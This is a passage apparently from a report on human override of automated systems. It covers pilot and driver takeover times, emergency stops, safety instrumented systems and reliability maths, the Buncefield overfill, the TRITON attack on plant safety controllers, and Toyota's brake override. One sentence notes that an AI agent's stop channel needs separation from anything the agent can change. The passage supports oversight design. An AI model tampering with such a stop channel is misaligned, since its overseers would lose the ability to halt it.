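Small samples are part of the difficulty. Cardosi and colleagues reported that the tests used to set pilots' training requirements usually involve only two or three crews, in addition to FAA pilots. If one crew in ten would mishandle a fault, three crews would have a 73% chance of all passing. Testers would need 29 crews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

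The 2020 law also requires these evaluations to include pilots from foreign airlines. Several FAA staff objected that differences in language, culture and training would make the results harder to interpret. They are right about very small tests, but airlines around the world fly these aircraft, and designers need to know how much their crews differ.

### How surprise slows pilots down

In simulator studies from the early 1980s, summarised by Cardosi and colleagues, pilots took 2 to 3 seconds to detect an alert requiring immediate action, 5 to 6 seconds to decide what to do, and 1 to 2 seconds to start doing it. The total was 8 to 11 seconds, more than half of it spent deciding.

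A surprise can take longer to resolve. The same review describes a 2015 experiment by Dehais and colleagues, in which a controller told pilots to speed up and descend. The autopilot levelled the aircraft to keep it from going too fast. Only seven of the 16 pilots worked out what had happened and reduced speed, taking 18 seconds on average. The pilots came from a French aerospace engineering school and varied widely in their experience with automation, so airline crews might do better.

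*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. When stalls, wind shear and engine failures were presented as the pilots had practised them, they responded appropriately and similarly. When the same events came without warning, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot. A pilot who passes a rehearsed test can therefore carry out the procedure, but may not recognise when to use it.

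Investigators have sometimes allowed far more time than certification does. After an Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River, the NTSB studied whether the plane could have reached an airport, allowing the crew 35 seconds to recognise what had happened and choose a course of action. Cardosi and colleagues noted that the NTSB cited no data for this figure. Still, 35 seconds is more realistic than four for a problem that a crew must first diagnose.

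### Drivers taking back control

Drivers' response times can vary widely even without an emergency. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied 26 drivers, aged 20 to 52, in a simulator at 70 mph. The automation asked them to take over in non-critical conditions, sometimes while they were doing another task. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reported that the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, the car would have travelled about 60 metres before the fastest takeover and 800 before the slowest. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advised designing for the range of times as well as the average.

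*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found that average takeover times were mostly a few seconds. Holding a phone or looking at another task slowed drivers down. They took over sooner in urgent situations, after an audible or vibrating alert, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. Many of these studies therefore measured drivers who were better prepared than someone who has let the car drive for an hour without incident.

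A driver can take over quickly but still control the car poorly. Researchers often measure takeover time only up to the first steering or braking input, but Merat and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In the time budget, *t*(effect) therefore has to include the time until the driver has the car under control.

### Bainbridge's argument

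In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skills its human backup needs. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over. Operators who rarely control a process by hand get worse at it and find it harder to recall what they know. They also need time to build the up-to-date picture of the process that they would have had if they had been controlling it continuously. Yet a takeover usually demands more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong.

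Bainbridge added that people cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. The automation may also hide a fault by compensating for it, as an autopilot does when ice builds up on one wing. The operator then notices the problem late and is slow to decide what to do.

More reliable automation makes the problem worse. If a fault occurs once every 100 hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year will deal with eight a year. At one fault every 10,000 hours, the same pilot will see one about every 12 years. The more reliable system can still be safer. If pilots mishandled 2% of the frequent faults and 50% of the rare ones, it would have only a quarter as many mishandled faults, but its designers could no longer count on the pilot as a backup.

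Later evidence supports part of Bainbridge's argument. Casner and three colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well. Their thinking had suffered more, and they had trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Deciding also took pilots the longest in the simulator studies of alerts.

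### Training, alerts and more time

Training can help if it includes surprises. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) divided 20 pilots into two groups to practise handling control problems in a simulator. The group given varied and unpredictable problems did better in a later surprise test than the group that knew what was coming. Bainbridge had warned, however, that instructors cannot simulate faults nobody has foreseen.

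Written instructions alone are a weak form of training. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add information on false angle-of-attack readings to the 737 MAX flight manual. The addition listed nine possible signs of the fault and told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. It did not mention MCAS, because the FAA thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the signs were not specific enough to identify an MCAS failure and that the FAA should have required training. Four months after the FAA's order, the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim.

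A well-designed alert can save time on diagnosis. When Dehais and colleagues gave pilots a cue that their input conflicted with the automation, all of them responded appropriately, and sooner. In early studies of a collision-avoidance system, pilots took one to seven seconds to respond to an instruction to climb or descend. With a later version that warned them of the other aircraft 40 seconds beforehand, they took less than two seconds on average, though they also received several instructions in the same session and may have improved with practice.

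Adding more alerts can make it harder for a crew to recognise a problem and respond in time. The NTSB compared the MAX accidents with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew recognise that the airspeed probes were blocked. A useful alert has to identify the cause or the first action to take, which is difficult when the software's own assessment of the situation is wrong.

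Designers can also stop relying on a fast response. The redesigned MCAS and the cross-computer trim monitor both deal with faults without waiting for the pilots. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a request to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a stop by itself. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have missed that deadline, but the car would already have been slowing down by the time they took over. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers have to limit the effects of a fault enough that the crew can keep flying while they work out what is wrong.

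## Emergency stops and independent safety systems

Most factory machines, unlike aircraft, can stop where they are, so designers can fit an emergency stop, usually a red button, that lets an operator halt the machine before anyone has worked out what is wrong. Some processes must also stop when nobody is watching, so engineers add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the process to a safe state. Either protection is of little use if the fault that makes it necessary also disables it.

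### The emergency stop

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the third edition of ISO 13850, sets the international rules for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with other protections, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

An emergency stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and until then no start command may restart anything it has stopped. The reset itself must not start the machine. Suppose a worker stops a conveyor because a colleague's sleeve is caught in it. If someone at the far end sees the belt standing still and presses "start", nothing happens. When the first worker releases the emergency button, the belt still does not move, which leaves time to check that the colleague is clear. In the original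 MCAS, by contrast, a pilot's correction re-armed the system.

ISO also requires a design that lets people press the button without first considering what will happen, which shortens *t*(decide) in the time budget. The 737 MAX's cutout switches would not have met this requirement, because pilots who used them also lost their own electric trim.

On a long production line, an emergency stop button may stop one section or the whole line. *Safety of machinery*, iTeh Standards' summary of the 2015 edition of the ISO standard, explains that the areas that different buttons stop may overlap, but people must be able to tell at each button what it stops. ISO does not accept an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safeguards, because it does nothing until somebody notices the danger. The standard does not apply to machines that an emergency stop would not make safer.

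### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes how they apply to a robot arm.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | A light conveyor that friction stops almost at once |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | A fast robot arm that brakes before losing power |
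| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and the power stays on | A robot arm that holds its position while a worker loads a part |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules out category 2 in dangerous situations. Category 2 leaves the power on, so a further fault could set the machine moving again.

Cutting the power immediately seems the safest choice, but it also removes the motors' ability to brake. Suppose a heavy roller feeds material at 10 metres per second. With the power off, friction slows it by 0.2 metres per second squared, so it takes 50 seconds to stop and feeds another 250 metres. If the motor brakes it at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in 2 seconds and 10 metres. (These figures are invented.)

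Losing power can also create a hazard. Some grinding machines hold a steel part in place with an electromagnet, called a magnetic chuck, and switching it off while the machine is still turning could throw the part from the machine. ISO therefore notes that magnetic chucks and braking devices may have to keep operating during an emergency stop.

A category 1 stop relies on the motor's controller, which may be the part that has failed. A separate timer can limit this risk by cutting the power after a fixed delay. If the delay is 3 seconds and the controller does not respond to the stop command, the roller feeds 30 metres at full speed and then another 250 as it coasts. Compared with cutting the power immediately, the controlled stop therefore saves 240 metres when it works and adds 30 when it does not. Judged by average distance alone, it is the better choice unless the controller fails to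 respond about nine times in ten.

### Safety instrumented systems

The purpose of a safety instrumented system is to achieve or maintain a safe state of the process (IEC, 2016). *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen et al., 2009) gives fire and gas detection and emergency shutdown as examples. A nuclear reactor's rapid shutdown, or scram, works on the same principle. Two related standards cover safety instrumented systems: IEC 61508, which applies to electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which adapts it for process industries such as oil and chemicals.

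On a fuel tank, the ordinary control system measures the level and manages the filling. The safety system has its own level sensor, controller and shutoff valve, and closes the valve only if the fuel rises above a set limit. If both systems shared a sensor and it stuck at a low reading, it could cause an overflow and also prevent the safety system from detecting it.

The same concern limits the protection that engineers may claim from the ordinary control system. The US Department of Energy's *FAQs for DOE-STD-1195-2011* (2015) allows the department's nuclear facilities to count that system as only one layer of protection, no matter how many safety functions it supports.

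A safety integrity level (SIL) states how reliable a safety function has to be. For functions that a plant needs only occasionally, The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives these ranges for the average chance that the function fails when needed:

| Level | Chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
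| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

### Proof tests and one channel

A shutoff valve may sit open for years, and if it seizes, nobody will know until it fails to close. Engineers look for such hidden faults with proof tests, in which they operate the equipment at regular intervals.

Let λ be the rate at which hidden dangerous faults occur and *T* the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the valve has failed is close to zero. It rises steadily to about λ*T* just before the next test, so the average over the interval is:

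probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

In an example from the 61508 Association, a valve and its actuating parts have 2.1 hidden dangerous faults per million hours. With a test every year (8,760 hours), λ*T* is 0.0184 and the average probability of failure is 0.0092, or about 1 in 109, so one valve only just reaches SIL 2.

Testing twice a year would halve that figure, but tests bring their own risks. Workers often need to disable the protection (a bypass) so that the test does not shut down the plant. If they forget to remove the bypass, the protection stays off until somebody notices.

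### Two channels with a shared cause

Now add a second valve in the same pipe, so that closing either one stops the flow. If the valves failed independently, the chance that both had failed at a given time *t* after the last test would be (λ*t*)². The average over the interval is λ²*T*²/3, which for these valves is about 1 in 8,900. (Squaring the one-valve average would give λ²*T*²/4, which is too low because both valves are at their least reliable just before the same test.)

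Real valves may share a supplier, a maintenance crew or a batch of dirty fluid. Engineers use β for the share of faults that disable both valves together. Leaving out repair time and the faults that the system detects by itself, the formula becomes:

probability of failure on demand ≈ (1 − β)²λ²*T*²/3 + βλ*T*/2

The first term covers separate faults that coincide, and the second covers common-cause failures. The second term has the same form as the formula for a single valve because one shared fault is enough to defeat both valves.

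| β | Separate faults | Shared faults | Chance that both valves fail | Part due to shared faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00011 | 0 | 1 in 8,900 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.00011 | 0.00018 | 1 in 3,400 | 63% |
| 5% | 0.00010 | 0.00046 | 1 in 1,800 | 82% |
| 10% | 0.00009 | 0.00092 | 1 in 990 | 91% |

The 61508 Association uses a β of 10% for its valves, meaning that 10% of faults disable both. With repair time included, it calculates that the pair would fail on about 1 in 950 demands, which just misses SIL 3. The second valve makes the protection about nine times as reliable, compared with about 80 times if the valves failed independently. Adding more valves of the same kind would barely help if the same 10% of faults disabled them all. Fitting a different type of valve, or having different people maintain it, could help more by lowering β.

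The Association's complete system has three pressure sensors, a set of safety computers and the two valves, and fails about once in 777 demands. The valves account for roughly 80% of the risk of failure and the computers for less than 1%, so better computers would barely reduce it.

Assumptions about testing matter much more. Closing a valve shows that it moves, but not that it seals. When the Association allowed for faults that the proof tests would miss, its estimate for the whole system worsened from 1 in 717 to 1 in 295. (The 717 already included a higher β for some of the other components.)

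The answer also depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure. The Association says that engineers usually take the most conservative value without properly evaluating it. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, instead give values based on operating experience. In their earlier handbook, Hauge and colleagues warned that uncritical calculations can produce "extremely 'good', but highly unrealistic figures", and recommended using the results mainly to compare designs and track trends.

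Voting on a third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists new requirements on common-cause failures among the revisions, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### Layers of protection

Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how often an accident will happen despite several protections. The analyst takes the frequency of the first failure and multiplies it by the chance that each later protection also fails. Here is an invented example for a fuel tank:

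- The level gauge sticks at a dangerous moment once every 5 years.
- The operator fails to notice 1 time in 10.
- An automatic high-level switch fails 1 time in 100.

The expected frequency of an overflow is 1/5 × 1/10 × 1/100, or once in 5,000 years. If the company's target is once in 100,000 years, it needs another layer that fails no more than 1 time in 20, which is within SIL 1.

This multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, counts a layer as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it cannot share a common-cause failure with any other layer in the calculation. In the example, an operator who judges the level only by the stuck gauge provides no protection. Removing that layer from the calculation raises the expected frequency to once in 500 years.

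### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing through a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England. *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's regulator of major industrial hazards, the COMAH Competent Authority, describes two protections against overfilling. A gauge showed the tank's level in the control room and could set off three alarms, and an independent high-level switch was supposed to close the pipeline valves automatically.

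The gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning. All three alarms depended on its reading, so none of them sounded. The high-level switch did not work either, and at 5:37 petrol began to spill from the top of the tank. By 6:01, when someone pressed the fire alarm, more than 250,000 litres had escaped and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. The alarm started a firewater pump, which probably produced the spark that ignited the cloud. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people but killed no one.

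The high-level switch had a lever for testing. Raising it simulated a full tank, and returning it to horizontal put the switch back into service. Lowering it disabled the switch, because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the same model to detect low levels as well. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor that installed the switch, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering and left it off. After a test, workers could leave the lever down, or it could drop by itself.

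The proof test could therefore disable a switch it had just shown to be working. The λ*T*/2 formula assumes that a test leaves the equipment working. If a test leaves it disabled, the probability of failure on demand is 1 until someone fixes it, and more frequent testing gives workers more chances to make the mistake. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, which is better than a padlock because nobody has to remember to use it.

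The gauge had stuck 14 times between 31 August and the accident, a rate of about 50 times a year. Using that rate in the example above raises the expected frequency of an overflow from once in 5,000 years to once in 20 years, even if the operator and the switch perform as assumed. This estimate is too high if the gauge often stuck at harmless moments. Supervisors did not record the faults consistently, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

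The gauge and the switch failed for different mechanical reasons, but the same weaknesses in management and maintenance allowed both faults to persist. Motherwell supplied and installed the switch and also maintained the gauge, and the depot's managers did not properly monitor either device. The Competent Authority found that staff depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable.

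Supervisors also had a red emergency stop button on their computer screen, but nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors did not know this. Motherwell had never tested it. To stop the pipeline that was filling Tank 912, staff had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site. A working button might have taken several minutes to close the valves. Petrol overflowed for 24 minutes before the explosion, so the button could still have reduced the spill, but only if someone had noticed early enough.

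A cross-check might have caught the stuck gauge much sooner. The Competent Authority reported that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm if the level did not rise during filling. According to a paper hosted by the European Union's Joint Research Centre, the installed system could already compare the expected and actual movement of fuel, but staff had not set up this function correctly for Tank 912.

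After the accident, investigators recommended automatic overfill protection that would be "physically and electrically separate" from the tank gauge, according to UKOPA (2008), a paper from the British pipeline operators' association. Separate wiring protects against a shared electrical fault, but it would not have kept the lever horizontal. The task group that followed up the recommendations also called for better management of maintenance, which addresses the cause of this failure more directly.

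Depot operators then had to work out what integrity level their overfill protection needed. UKOPA reported that regulators found fundamental errors in a sample of these assessments. Reviewers also found that analysts were inconsistent about whether the failure that started an accident could also disable a protection layer meant to stop it.

### The 2017 attack on a plant's safety controllers

Reliability formulas assume that failures are accidental, but an attacker can choose when a protection fails. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes an attack on a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June and August 2017. The attackers got into the plant's networks, moved through them to its safety instrumented system, and installed malware on the controllers. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian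 state research institute.

The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, which announced an indictment of one of the institute's employees, alleges that the attackers wanted to stop the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal. No court has tested these allegations. The malware instead caused a fault, and the safety systems automatically shut the refinery down twice.

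*The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of an E&E News investigation, places the August shutdown at a refinery on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The FBI explains that several controllers had detected an anomaly caused by bugs in the malware and put the plant into a safe state. The engineers in the control room had noticed nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. The investigation after the shutdown uncovered the malware.

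The shutdown supports designing controllers to stop the process when they detect an internal fault. It is weaker evidence that the plant was secure, because the attackers had already gained control of the safety system and their own programming errors exposed them. Without those errors, the malware might have stayed hidden until the plant needed an emergency shutdown.

An attack like this undermines the calculations for redundancy. If two controllers run the same software on the same network, an attack that defeats one will probably defeat the other, so β is close to 100%. Layer-of-protection analysis has a similar problem, because an attacker who controls both the ordinary and safety systems could cause a dangerous condition and disable the protection against it. IEC 61508 deals mainly with accidental failures and leaves most security requirements to other standards.

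The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks and keeping their controllers in locked cabinets. It also recommends an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in the mode that allows changes to its program. If other systems need data from the safety system, a one-way gateway can send the data out without letting commands in. An AI agent's stop channel needs similar separation from anything the agent can change.

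Engineers can also include a protection that has no software. Excess pressure in a vessel pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve, and an attacker who controls every computer on the site cannot command the valve to stay shut. The valve still needs proof tests, because corrosion can jam it.

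## Brake override in cars

A driver whose car speeds up unexpectedly will usually press the brake. In most older cars, the brake slows the wheels but doesn't cut the engine's power. If the throttle is stuck open, the driver has to overpower the engine with the brakes, much as the first officer at Nagoya had to push against the autopilot. Brake-throttle override is software that cuts the engine's power when the driver brakes. A fatal crash in California in 2009 was a major reason it became standard equipment.

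### The crash near San Diego

On 28 August 2009, a Lexus ES350 travelling at very high speed failed to stop at the end of Highway 125 near San Diego, and four people died. The driver had served in the California Highway Patrol for 19 years, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012), a proposal from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that investigators found stacked floor mats in the driver's footwell, including an unsecured one that was wrong for the car, and evidence that the mats had trapped the accelerator pedal. The car was on loan, and a previous borrower had reported that it accelerated unprompted to more than 80 mph.

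The driver had braked for so long that heat destroyed some of the brake parts. Investigators could not tell whether he also tried shifting to neutral or switching off the engine. Either would have stopped the engine from driving the wheels, but neither was simple in an unfamiliar car. The Lexus had a start button instead of a key, and a driver had to hold it down for about three seconds to stop the engine while the car was moving. It had no dedicated disconnect button like the one on a pilot's control wheel.

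### How an open throttle weakens the brakes

A car's brakes can usually overcome its engine if the driver presses hard and keeps pressing. In normal driving, a booster supplies much of the braking force. Most boosters use the partial vacuum that a petrol engine creates in its intake manifold, the passage that carries air to the cylinders, when the throttle is mostly closed. When the throttle is wide open, air flows in freely and most of this vacuum disappears. The booster then has only a small stored reserve, which the driver can soon use up by pumping the pedal. After that, according to NHTSA, the driver may have to press many times harder than in daily driving.

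The following example uses invented figures for a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph). The driver presses the pedal equally hard each time, and losing the booster cuts the braking to a quarter.

| Situation | Push from the engine | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle closed, booster working | 0 m/s² | 8 m/s² | Stops in 56 metres |
| Throttle open, booster working | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | Stops in 90 metres |
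| Throttle open, booster exhausted | 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² | Speeds up |
| Throttle closed again, booster still exhausted | 0 m/s² | 2 m/s² | Stops in 225 metres |

A driver in the situation described in the third row will probably conclude that the brakes have failed. Many people who complained to NHTSA about a stuck accelerator said their brakes had failed, even when they had eventually stopped the car by pressing the brake pedal harder.

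Braking gently for a long time is also a problem, because the brakes heat up and grip less well. When a driver holds a car at a steady speed against an open throttle, the brakes turn the engine's power into heat. If the car weighs 1,700 kilograms and its engine delivers 150 kilowatts, the brakes absorb as much energy every five seconds as in a full stop from 67 mph (ignoring air resistance and losses in the transmission). One driver told NHTSA of reaching 80 mph with a stuck accelerator and getting down only to 60 by riding the brakes. Shifting to neutral finally worked, but by then the brakes were ruined.

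The best response is therefore to brake once, hard, without letting up. NHTSA found that startled drivers often did something else, such as pressing too lightly or stabbing at the pedal. In the authority inequality, *M* (the most that the person can counter) shrinks while the person is trying to use it.

### How brake-throttle override works

The override prevents this contest by reducing the engine's push. NHTSA described the usual sequence:

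1. The engine control system continuously checks the positions of the brake and accelerator pedals.
2. It detects a conflict when the driver is braking while the accelerator is still calling for power.
3. In some cars, it checks other conditions, such as the car's speed, the engine's speed, how far the brake pedal has moved and which pedal moved first.
4. It may wait for up to about a second.
5. It reduces or ignores the accelerator's command by closing the throttle, cutting the fuel or, in an electric car, reducing the current to the motor.

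The driver can then stop with ordinary effort. If the system closes the throttle, it may also restore the vacuum that the booster needs.

The extra checks and the delay allow for drivers who use both pedals on purpose, such as when positioning a trailer at very low speed. A driver who presses the brake first and then the accelerator probably means to do so, and some systems do not reduce engine power in that case. As with an autopilot's force threshold, making the override less likely to act by mistake can also make it fail to act in a real emergency. If a fault opened the throttle while the driver was already braking, the sequence would look much like a deliberate manoeuvre. Restricting this exception to very low speeds limits the danger, although a car can still hit a pedestrian in a car park.

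The override does nothing if the driver presses only the accelerator, mistaking it for the brake. NHTSA's deputy administrator, Ronald Medford, thought pedal mistakes were the most likely explanation for the incidents in Toyotas. The Motor Report's *Toyota US* quotes him as saying that drivers had stepped on the accelerator "instead of the brake, or in addition to the brake". An override could help only the drivers who had pressed both pedals.

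### The dispute over Toyota's software

The floor mats explained the San Diego crash, and in January 2010 Toyota also recalled accelerator pedals that could stick. Toyota had also replaced the cable between pedal and throttle with sensors, software and a motor, and many people suspected the electronics could open the throttle by themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Unintended Acceleration in Passenger Vehicles* found no consensus on the cause at the time, but Toyota was already adding override software to some recalled and new cars.

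NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine the electronics in Toyotas. After ten months, they had not identified an electronic cause of large, unintended throttle openings. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced the results in February 2011, saying that NASA and NHTSA had also found no mechanical causes beyond the already known sticking and trapped pedals. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, said there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas. That overstated the finding, since failing to find a fault in complex software does not prove that none exists. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of the investigation, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to see how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

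The strongest public evidence against the software emerged in an Oklahoma court in October 2013, in *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout and the family of her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, had sued over a 2007 crash in a 2005 Camry that injured Bookout and killed Schwarz. One of their experts, the software engineer Michael Barr, had studied Toyota's source code. He testified that a single task, one of the programs running concurrently on the engine computer, controlled the throttle and also ran several of the protections against throttle faults. He said corrupted memory could stop that task while leaving the throttle open, and the computer's monitoring might not detect the failure.

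Barr also described a backup check that could cut engine power when the driver pressed or released the brake. But if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the check might not act until they took their foot completely off the pedal, which few people in a runaway car would try. Like the original MCAS, this design relied on people doing something unnatural under stress.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before it decided on punitive damages. Barr had shown a way that the software could fail without leaving a trace, so nobody could prove that this had happened in Bookout's car, but a civil jury needed only to find it more likely than not. NASA's conclusion and Barr's are compatible, because NASA reported finding no evidence that such a failure caused these incidents, while Barr argued that the design allowed one. Barr's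 point matters more to an engineer deciding what protections a car needs, since protections have to cover possible faults as well as confirmed ones.

### Can the override survive a software fault?

According to NASA's report, as quoted by NHTSA, a brake that can override the throttle command provides "a broad defense against unintended engine power", whether the cause is electronic, software or mechanical. The advantage is that neither the driver nor the car has to diagnose the problem. The car responds to a trapped pedal, a faulty sensor or a software error in the same way, by stopping the engine from driving it forward while the driver brakes.

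The faults a brake override can protect against depend on what it checks and where it runs. An override that checks only whether both pedals are pressed will miss an error that opens the throttle while the accelerator pedal is at rest. To catch that error, it would have to compare the brake with the throttle's actual position or the engine's output. If the throttle has physically jammed, a command to close it will not work, but cutting the fuel will.

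The more serious limit is common-cause failure. NHTSA describes the override as a function of the engine control system, so a fault in the engine computer could both open the throttle and disable the override. Barr testified that Toyota had put the override for its later cars in the same software task that controlled the throttle. Such an override still protects against a trapped accelerator pedal, because the computer is working properly in that case. To protect against a computer fault, designers could put the override on a separate processor with its own circuit for cutting the fuel. The ordinary brakes provide another layer of protection, since the brake pedal's hydraulic connection to the wheels does not pass through the engine computer. However, they may have to work against an open throttle with a failing booster.

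### The rule that NHTSA proposed and withdrew

In April 2012 NHTSA proposed adding the override to Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 124, which covers accelerator controls. The standard dates from the 1970s and requires the throttle to return to idle when the driver releases the pedal or when one part of the linkage disconnects. The proposed rule would have required vehicles with electronic throttles and a fully loaded weight of up to 10,000 pounds to stop within a set distance while a tester held the accelerator down.

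NHTSA expected the brake override rule to cost little, because almost all new light vehicles already had an override. It had no statistical estimate of how many deaths or injuries the rule would prevent. Its records from about ten years contained thousands of complaints of unintended acceleration, but only some appeared to involve stuck or trapped pedals.

NHTSA summarised the objections in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019), its notice withdrawing the proposal. Some drivers said the override would interfere with heel-and-toe shifting, a technique in which the driver brakes and presses the accelerator with the same foot while changing gear. They wanted an exemption for manual cars, whose clutch already lets the driver disconnect the engine. Others argued that hard braking was enough, or that the override would not address electronic faults. Manufacturers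 generally supported the aim but wanted clearer test conditions, and they strongly opposed the proposal's separate update to the return-to-idle tests for electronic throttles.

NHTSA withdrew both parts in May 2019. Manufacturers had shown that every light vehicle on sale in the United States for model year 2018 had an override, and NHTSA did not expect any manufacturer to remove it. It dropped the electronic throttle tests because they covered only disconnected parts, and NHTSA had no evidence that loose wires were a serious risk in modern cars. Throttle software had also become too closely tied to the car's other systems to regulate separately.

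The first reason is good evidence that a rule would not have put overrides into many more cars. But a rule would also have set a minimum standard of performance. Without that standard, each manufacturer decides how long the override waits before acting and when it stays inactive. The withdrawal notice also cited substantial challenges in developing objective tests for the override, whereas the 2012 proposal had described its test as nearly identical to existing brake tests.

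### Cars without a brake pedal

On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed removing the requirement for manual brake controls from vehicles that only an automated driving system can drive. FMVSS No. 135, the standard for light vehicle brakes, requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Vehicles that keep manual driving controls would still need both. (No federal standard requires an accelerator pedal, as Cannon (2026), in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, reported.)

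The proposal calls for on-board systems that apply the brakes in place of a pedal. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a manufacturer could not rely on a system in which only someone outside the vehicle can send the braking signal. The "service brake control" would be legally redefined as the part that turns the electronic command into braking force. The required stopping distances would stay the same, but testers would measure them from when the automation sends its command instead of when a foot presses the pedal. Neither measurement includes the time taken to notice a hazard and decide to brake, so the proposal covers whether the car can stop but not whether it will brake when it should.

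Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites a footnote in which NHTSA takes "no position at this time" on how passengers should direct a vehicle to stop or how the vehicle should respond. For now, NHTSA would rely on its power to act against safety defects, and performance standards would follow later.

There is a reasonable case for removing the brake pedal, because a passenger could interfere with the automation by pressing it accidentally, and passengers who are reading or facing backwards cannot be expected to brake for traffic in time. Passengers may still notice a fire, a medical emergency or a flooded road before the automation does. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommended that they have some means of interrupting a trip (AVSC, 2020). According to WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in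 Autonomous Vehicles*, this could be a button that brings the car to a controlled stop, a call to the fleet's staff, or both. The staff may restart the car after a passenger stops it, so they need a reliable way to find out why the passenger wanted to stop.

A stop button of this kind may only send a request to the automation, which may fail if the automation has failed, whereas a conventional pedal reaches the brakes by a separate path. AAMVA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 135 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), comments from the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, urged NHTSA to keep manual brakes for passengers and emergency workers. It also asked NHTSA to settle how passenger stops and on-board braking would work together before removing the old controls. This order makes sense because manufacturers will otherwise design vehicles around an undefined stop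 control. The Transportation Trades Department's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 135 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), from a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and first set enforceable standards for automated driving. It cited driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, though a brake pedal would not have helped if the cars were empty.

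NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period to 26 August, and the proposal still appears to be pending in early December. Until a final rule takes effect, a manufacturer needs an exemption to leave out the brake pedal. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel or brake pedal, received one that runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives the limit as 5,000 vehicles, but ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives it as 2,500.

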